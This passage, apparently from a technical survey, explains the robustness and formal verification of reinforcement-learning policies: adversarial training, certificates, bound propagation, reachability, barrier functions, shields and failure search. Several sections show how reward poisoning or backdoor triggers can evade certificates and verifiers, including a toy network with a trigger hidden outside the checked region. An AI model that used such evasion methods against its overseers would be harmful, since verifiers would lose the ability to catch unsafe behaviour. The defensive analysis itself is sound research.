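Adversarial training lets the agent practise under attack, in the hope that it will learn to cope. It avoids the cost of noise in service but provides no proof. Early versions often failed. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots in three ways and measured their scores without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks:

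| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacks on half the training steps | Penalty for changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

Simply adding attacks to training ruined the robots' ordinary performance. The third method, Zhang and colleagues' own, penalises the agent for the largest change in its actions that an allowed alteration could cause, to reduce D in their bound.

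An agent's score under attack depends on which attack is used. The ordinary Walker2d agent scored 4,589 under an older attack but 914 under the strongest one. A good score is also not a certificate of resilience. An agent trained with one version of the penalty method kept a perfect score in Pong under attack, but the researchers' verification method could not certify any of the agent's actions.

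A trainer can also use reinforcement learning to train the attacker, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does, training the agent and attacker in turns. According to Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a second learner roughly doubles the computation. Their method, Advis, instead reuses the agent's ordinary training runs. It estimates how likely each recorded action would have been under the worst alteration and reweights the run accordingly. If the cart turns right with probability 0.9 normally and 0.6 under attack, a run with that turn gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. A second such turn lowers the weight to 0.44, so the estimate accounts for how errors build up over a run.

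Andam and colleagues also found that the attacker settings that work best against one agent often fail against another. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore conclude that an agent is robust when the attacker was just badly tuned. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200, and reported that Advis had the best worst-case performance on simulated robots. This is much stronger evidence than a test with one attack, but a better attacker could still overturn the result.

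The same approach works for altered actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can add a limited error to each action, such as a steering angle. Their agent learns a second set of Q-values that assume the worst error at every future step, and uses them to improve its policy. They prove that this process converges to the best policy against such an attacker if every calculation is exact. The version for neural networks searches for the worst error by trial steps and may miss it, so the proof does not certify the trained network. In their experiments, this version made agents more robust to several kinds of action attack.

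### Robustly wrong

All the certificates for actions compare a policy's action on the altered observation with its action on the true one. CROP's radius is the largest alteration that leaves the action unchanged. If someone poisoned the rewards during training, the action on the true observation is already the attacker's choice, and the certificate guarantees that small alterations won't change it.

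Poisoning can even increase the radius. The cart with average Q-values of 8 and 5 had a radius of 0.42σ for its right turn. Suppose training on false rewards had instead produced average Q-values of 9 for a left turn and 2 for a right turn. The radius for the left turn would then be 1.06σ, two and a half times as large.

Robust training may make matters worse for the same reason. For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues' penalty treats the action the agent currently values most as correct. If the rewards were poisoned, the penalty would presumably reinforce the action the attacker wants, although none of these papers tests this.

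Kumar and colleagues bound the true return, which depends on how good the behaviour is, so their certificate can reveal a bad policy if the trainer measures returns in a trusted environment with trusted rewards. A cart that always turns left would then get a certificate of 5, whatever the budget, and a trainer who knew that 9 was possible would see that something was wrong. If the trainer used the poisoned rewards, which give 10 for a left turn at the junction, the same cart would get a certificate of 10 and look better than a good one.

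The certificate also offers some protection against backdoors, because the theorem holds however the policy was trained. It covers every hidden trigger whose total size is within the budget. But a sticker that changes 25 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of 2.5 in a single image. With σ = 0.1, that is 25 times σ, and the guaranteed return is practically zero.

A bound on return can't detect a policy that scores well while doing something the trainer doesn't want, like the expert policies that Xu and Singh installed. But the same theorem applies to any event that an observer could check at the end of an episode, so the trainer can use it to bound how often the unwanted behavior occurs. If the cart enters a forbidden area in 0.1% of trusted test runs, then with B/σ = 0.5 no attack within the budget can raise that figure above about 0.5%, leaving aside sampling error. The trainer does have to think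 of the forbidden area before running the test.

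## Can formal verification prove a learned policy safe?

A smoothing certificate relies on probabilities estimated from test runs, so it always has a small chance of being wrong. Formal verification analyzes the policy's weights and covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that tests would miss. It also doesn't depend on the training rewards. If false rewards taught the warehouse cart to turn left at the junction, no sound method could prove that it always reaches the loading dock.

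*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks, which cover a single decision, from multi-step checks, which cover whole trajectories. A step-wise check needs only the policy's network, while a multi-step check also needs a model of the environment to predict where each action leads.

### Checking one decision

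A step-wise check takes a network f, an input region X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The region usually contains one observation and everything within a given distance of it, to allow for sensor noise. The policy is safe on the region if no input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. Some papers, such as *When to Trust AI* (2023), call the region a precondition and pair it with a postcondition that describes the acceptable outputs.

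In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and its network scores three actions: forward, left and right. X contains all the distance readings close to the current ones, and an output is unsafe if forward has the highest score. (The survey prints the condition for a safe output as the unsafe set, evidently by mistake.)

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Exact solvers, which are both sound and complete, turn the policy network into logical constraints and search for an input that violates the safety property. But the problem is NP-hard, so they can be very slow on large networks.

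Bound propagation is usually faster. It passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, and ends with a range that contains every possible output. Suppose the output is a safety margin, such as the best safe action's score minus the unsafe action's score. There are three possible results:

- If the lower bound is above zero, the policy is safe on the whole region.
- If the upper bound is below zero, the policy is unsafe on the whole region.
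- If zero lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive. A single input with a negative margin would then prove the policy unsafe, but the bounds alone don't show whether one exists.

The survey's formal definition of this method gives only the case in which every output is unsafe.

Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the margin

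m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

The first term lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1, so these bounds are inconclusive. The lower bound is too low because it combines the first term's value at x = 0 with the value of ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 1.

Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0, so the margin is at least 0.1. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1. Both halves are safe, so the whole region is safe.

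One cut was enough here, but with 20 inputs, halving every range gives about a million boxes, and halving the ranges again gives about a trillion. A verifier can also split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off, but 300 undecided units would allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose, and many replace fixed ranges with linear bounds that depend on the input. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x throughout the region and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never more than 0.5x. The margin is therefore at least 0.5x + 0.1, which proves safety without a split.

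Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Tools with tight linear bounds scaled best, but even these take exponential time in the worst case.

### From one decision to a whole flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a policy by planning in an MDP and then compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks. Much of the research on verifying these networks concerns single decisions, such as whether they order a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. But in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that ordering a turn doesn't ensure that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the system advises next.

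Bak and Tran started from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. To make the problem finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. If the search reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, about ten nautical miles apart, it had found an unsafe flight. They then replayed that flight with the original networks and no rounding.

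The search found real failures within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into the faster aircraft's path. The method could prove safety only in a narrower range, with the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases, and it applies to a system that rounds its inputs.

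Random testing would probably have missed many of these failures. When the aircraft started at different heights, Bak and Tran found only about one near-collision in 21 million simulated encounters. However, their proof assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. It also checks for collisions only once a second.

Reachability analysis can also run forwards, from a set of starting states to every state the agent could reach. Most methods overestimate this set, and the errors compound. If each step made the set 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times its true width after 50 steps. Exact methods avoid this error, but *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that their sets become more complex with every undecided ReLU unit. The number of such units depends on the network, the starting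 set and the number of steps.

Most successful proofs have therefore concerned small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also describes high dimensions and long runs as a practical limit. More recently, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on larger systems, with up to 72 dimensions, and tests on physical robots. It models the dynamics with neural networks, so its guarantee applies to a robot only as far as the learned model is accurate. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) handles a simulated swimmer with 28 dimensions, but its guarantee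 holds only with a stated probability.

### Rules about time, barriers and shields

Some requirements concern the order of events as well as the states to avoid. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). For the warehouse cart, a trainer might write

□ ¬(in the bay ∧ lorry reversing) ∧ ◇ at the dock

which means that the cart never enters the bay while a lorry is reversing, and that it eventually reaches the dock. A cart that always turns left satisfies the first part and violates the second. To check the formula, a verifier turns it into a small machine that tracks which parts the cart has fulfilled, and combines this machine with a model of the warehouse. The model must list the states, the possible moves and the facts that hold in each state. The combination can be exponentially larger than the original model, and Manganaris and colleagues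 consider it unrealistic in most robot tasks to assume that a finite model describes the environment faithfully.

A barrier certificate avoids calculating every reachable state. It is a function B that is zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. The policy must also never move from a state where B is zero or less to one where B is positive. Any run that starts safely then stays safe forever. For a cart driving towards a wall, a suitable function is

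B = v²/(2b) − d

where v is the cart's speed, b is its braking power and d is its distance from the wall. The first term is the stopping distance. A cart that travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop, so the policy must start braking at least that far from the wall. If worn brakes reduce b to 0.8, the cart needs 2.5 metres, and the proof no longer applies.

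For complicated robots, nobody can write such a function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. Manganaris and colleagues note that the network can be trained on recorded trajectories, without an explicit model, and that this approach scales better than most alternatives. But a function that meets the conditions on the recorded trajectories may violate them elsewhere, so researchers have to verify this second network too, which again requires a model of the dynamics.

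While the agent is running, a shield checks each proposed action against a model of its possible consequences and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to danger. The guarantee covers the policy and shield together, so it holds even if an attacker trained the policy. So far, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with a finite set of states. Runtime monitors only watch for violations or signs of failure so that someone can stop the agent. Researchers have used them on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

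### Checking an agent that faces an adversary

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) applied a probabilistic model checker to an agent under attack. A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the probability of an event in a finite model. The agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid while a second agent learned to collide with it. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for every other step.

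They tried three defences. Two were forms of reward shaping, one based on the distance to the goal and the other on how often the agent had avoided collisions in a square. The third made the agent take its second-best action whenever the best one would lead to a collision.

| Defence | Collision rate after training | Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps | Probability of ever reaching it |
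|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping by distance | 5% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shaping by past collisions | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best action | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of these agents is safe. The result of verification also depends heavily on which property is checked. The agent in the last row would have passed a check for collisions alone, even though it never reaches its goal.

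Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy against a fixed opponent, so the distance bonus must have helped by changing how the agent learned. As printed, the formula gives distant squares a higher potential, which would discourage the agent from approaching the goal. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

The probabilities are exact only for the model, which the researchers built from the agent's Q-values and 100 further episodes. The model's states include the agent's position but not the adversary's, so it can't represent an agent that reacts to where the adversary is. This may explain why the probabilities seem to conflict with the training rewards. With distance-based shaping, the agent's average reward during training was about 23 per episode. Unless that figure includes large shaping bonuses, the agent must have reached the goal much more often than one time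 in ten.

### Searching for failures

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit for finding failures in simulation. The user specifies which features of a scene may vary, such as the positions and colours of cars, and writes a property that should hold. The program picks a value for each feature, runs the simulator and scores the result. It can use earlier scores to choose values more likely to cause a failure.

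In one test with VerifAI, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. The car's neural network couldn't detect the cones if the vehicle was orange, and the car crashed. The orange vehicle acted much like a backdoor trigger, though nobody had installed one. In another test, a policy trained to balance a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled settings.

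Even if 1,000 independent random tests had found no failures, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of settings drawn this way cause a failure. An attacker needs only one such setting and doesn't choose it at random.

*Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms in Autonomous Systems* (Seo, 2022) used VerifAI to test a learner trained while an attacker strengthened or weakened its control signals by up to 20%. The defence randomly varied how strongly the controls responded to different measurements, which was meant to make the system harder to predict. In 500 tests with a pole on a cart, the defence helped slightly when the signals were strengthened and made little difference when they were weakened. With a simulated Cessna 172, it helped considerably against strengthened signals but again not against weakened ones.

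The aircraft results come from 100 tests for each version of the learner, divided into nine levels of attack, so each average covers only about 11 tests. Seo also tested only one kind of attack with one adjustable number, which gives little evidence of how the learner would perform against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Despite the title, the method searches for failures and proves nothing about untested attacks.

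| Method | What it needs to know about the environment | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise verification | Only which observations to cover | No unsafe decision in the region |
| Closed-loop reachability | How each action changes the state, with limits on the error | No unsafe run in the model |
| Temporal-logic model checking | A finite model with labelled states | The property holds in the model, or has a known probability |
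| Barrier certificate | The dynamics, to check the conditions everywhere | The agent never leaves the safe region in the model |
| Shield | The possible consequences of each action | The shield blocks unsafe actions, if its model and sensors are right |
| Runtime monitor | A property or signs of failure | No alarm so far |
| VerifAI | A simulator | The search found no failure |

### What a correct proof can miss

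An attacker can hide a backdoor outside the region that the verifier checks. Suppose the tiny network had one more unit:

m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1 − 10 · ReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, the new unit outputs zero, so the safety proof still holds and no check restricted to that region can distinguish the two networks. At x = 1.2, however, the margin is 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.1 − 2 = −1.4, and the modified network makes the unsafe choice.

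Backdoor triggers also lie outside the ordinary observations. A check around each ordinary observation rules out triggers small enough to fit inside the checked region. But *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this doesn't help when the trigger is a physical object or a meaningful feature of the scene, because neither is a small change to the input.

A malicious simulator can corrupt a multi-step proof in another way. In the simulator described earlier, when the policy chooses to turn left at a sticker, the simulator secretly turns the cart right, and it reaches the dock. A trainer who builds the model from the simulator's records could then prove that the cart always reaches the dock, even when the sticker is present. The proof would hold for the simulator but not for the warehouse. Comparing the simulator's physics with the real world might not expose the attack,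 since Rathbun and colleagues alter only which action the simulator carries out.

Verification also can't detect violations of a rule that nobody wrote down. If the trainer checks only that the cart never hits anything, the policy of always turning left may pass without the attacker having to hide it from the verifier.

### Checking more than the usual region

Widening the region can expose a hidden trigger. In the tiny network, extending the range to 1.2 would reveal the unsafe choice. But for a camera, the region of all possible images includes the junction, the aisle and meaningless noise, and the cart should not take the same action in all of them. The trainer needs a way to include triggers and still know which action is right.

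Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, show how to check that an image classifier has no backdoor trigger of a given kind. They assume that the trigger is a patch of known size, placed in the same position on every image, but allow any pattern inside it. A trigger that works on at least 90% of images will work on all five images in a random group with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So if a verifier can show that more than 41% of such groups have no patch that fools the classifier on all five images, then no trigger of this kind works on at least 90% of images. The verifier estimates this share from a random sample of groups, so the conclusion carries a small risk of error.

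In a simpler test with 51 networks that classify handwritten digits, they checked whether any 3 × 3 patch could make a network assign the same chosen digit to all of about 100 images. They ruled this out in 455 of 510 cases, although a patch that fooled 99 of the images could still exist. Ruling out patches with a 90% success rate took much longer, about half an hour for a network with three layers of ten units and nearly six hours for one with five layers of 50. In one network trained on clean data, the search found two patches that worked at least 80% of the time.

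Pham and Sun's method might extend to reinforcement learning, since a policy that chooses from a short list of actions also assigns each image to a category, but they don't test this. They also exclude most triggers that change with the image. *CBD* (2023) instead certifies that a backdoor in a classifier will be detected. It covers triggers that work reliably, which an attacker would prefer, while robustness certificates cover weak ones.

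Verification can also list all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, instead of checking whether any exist. A trainer could use the list to see where a policy needs more training or a shield. Exact lists are extremely slow to compute. On one aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region. On three other tasks, the approximate methods that Marzari and colleagues compare found between 75% and 90%. An attacker's trigger could lie in the part they missed, and all of them search only the region the trainer specifies.

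Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions after different histories. A verifier has to consider every history that could occur without including impossible ones. Transformers add another difficulty because, unlike ReLU networks, they are not piecewise linear. Marzari and colleagues list both as open problems. The transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained against poisoned rewards is a policy of this kind.

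A shield can block an unsafe action without finding the trigger. If a sticker makes the cart steer into a reversing lorry, the shield can stop it, provided it gets the lorry's position from a sensor the attacker doesn't control. But if the sticker only makes the cart turn left at the junction, the shield will allow the turn, because driving to the shelf breaks no safety rule.
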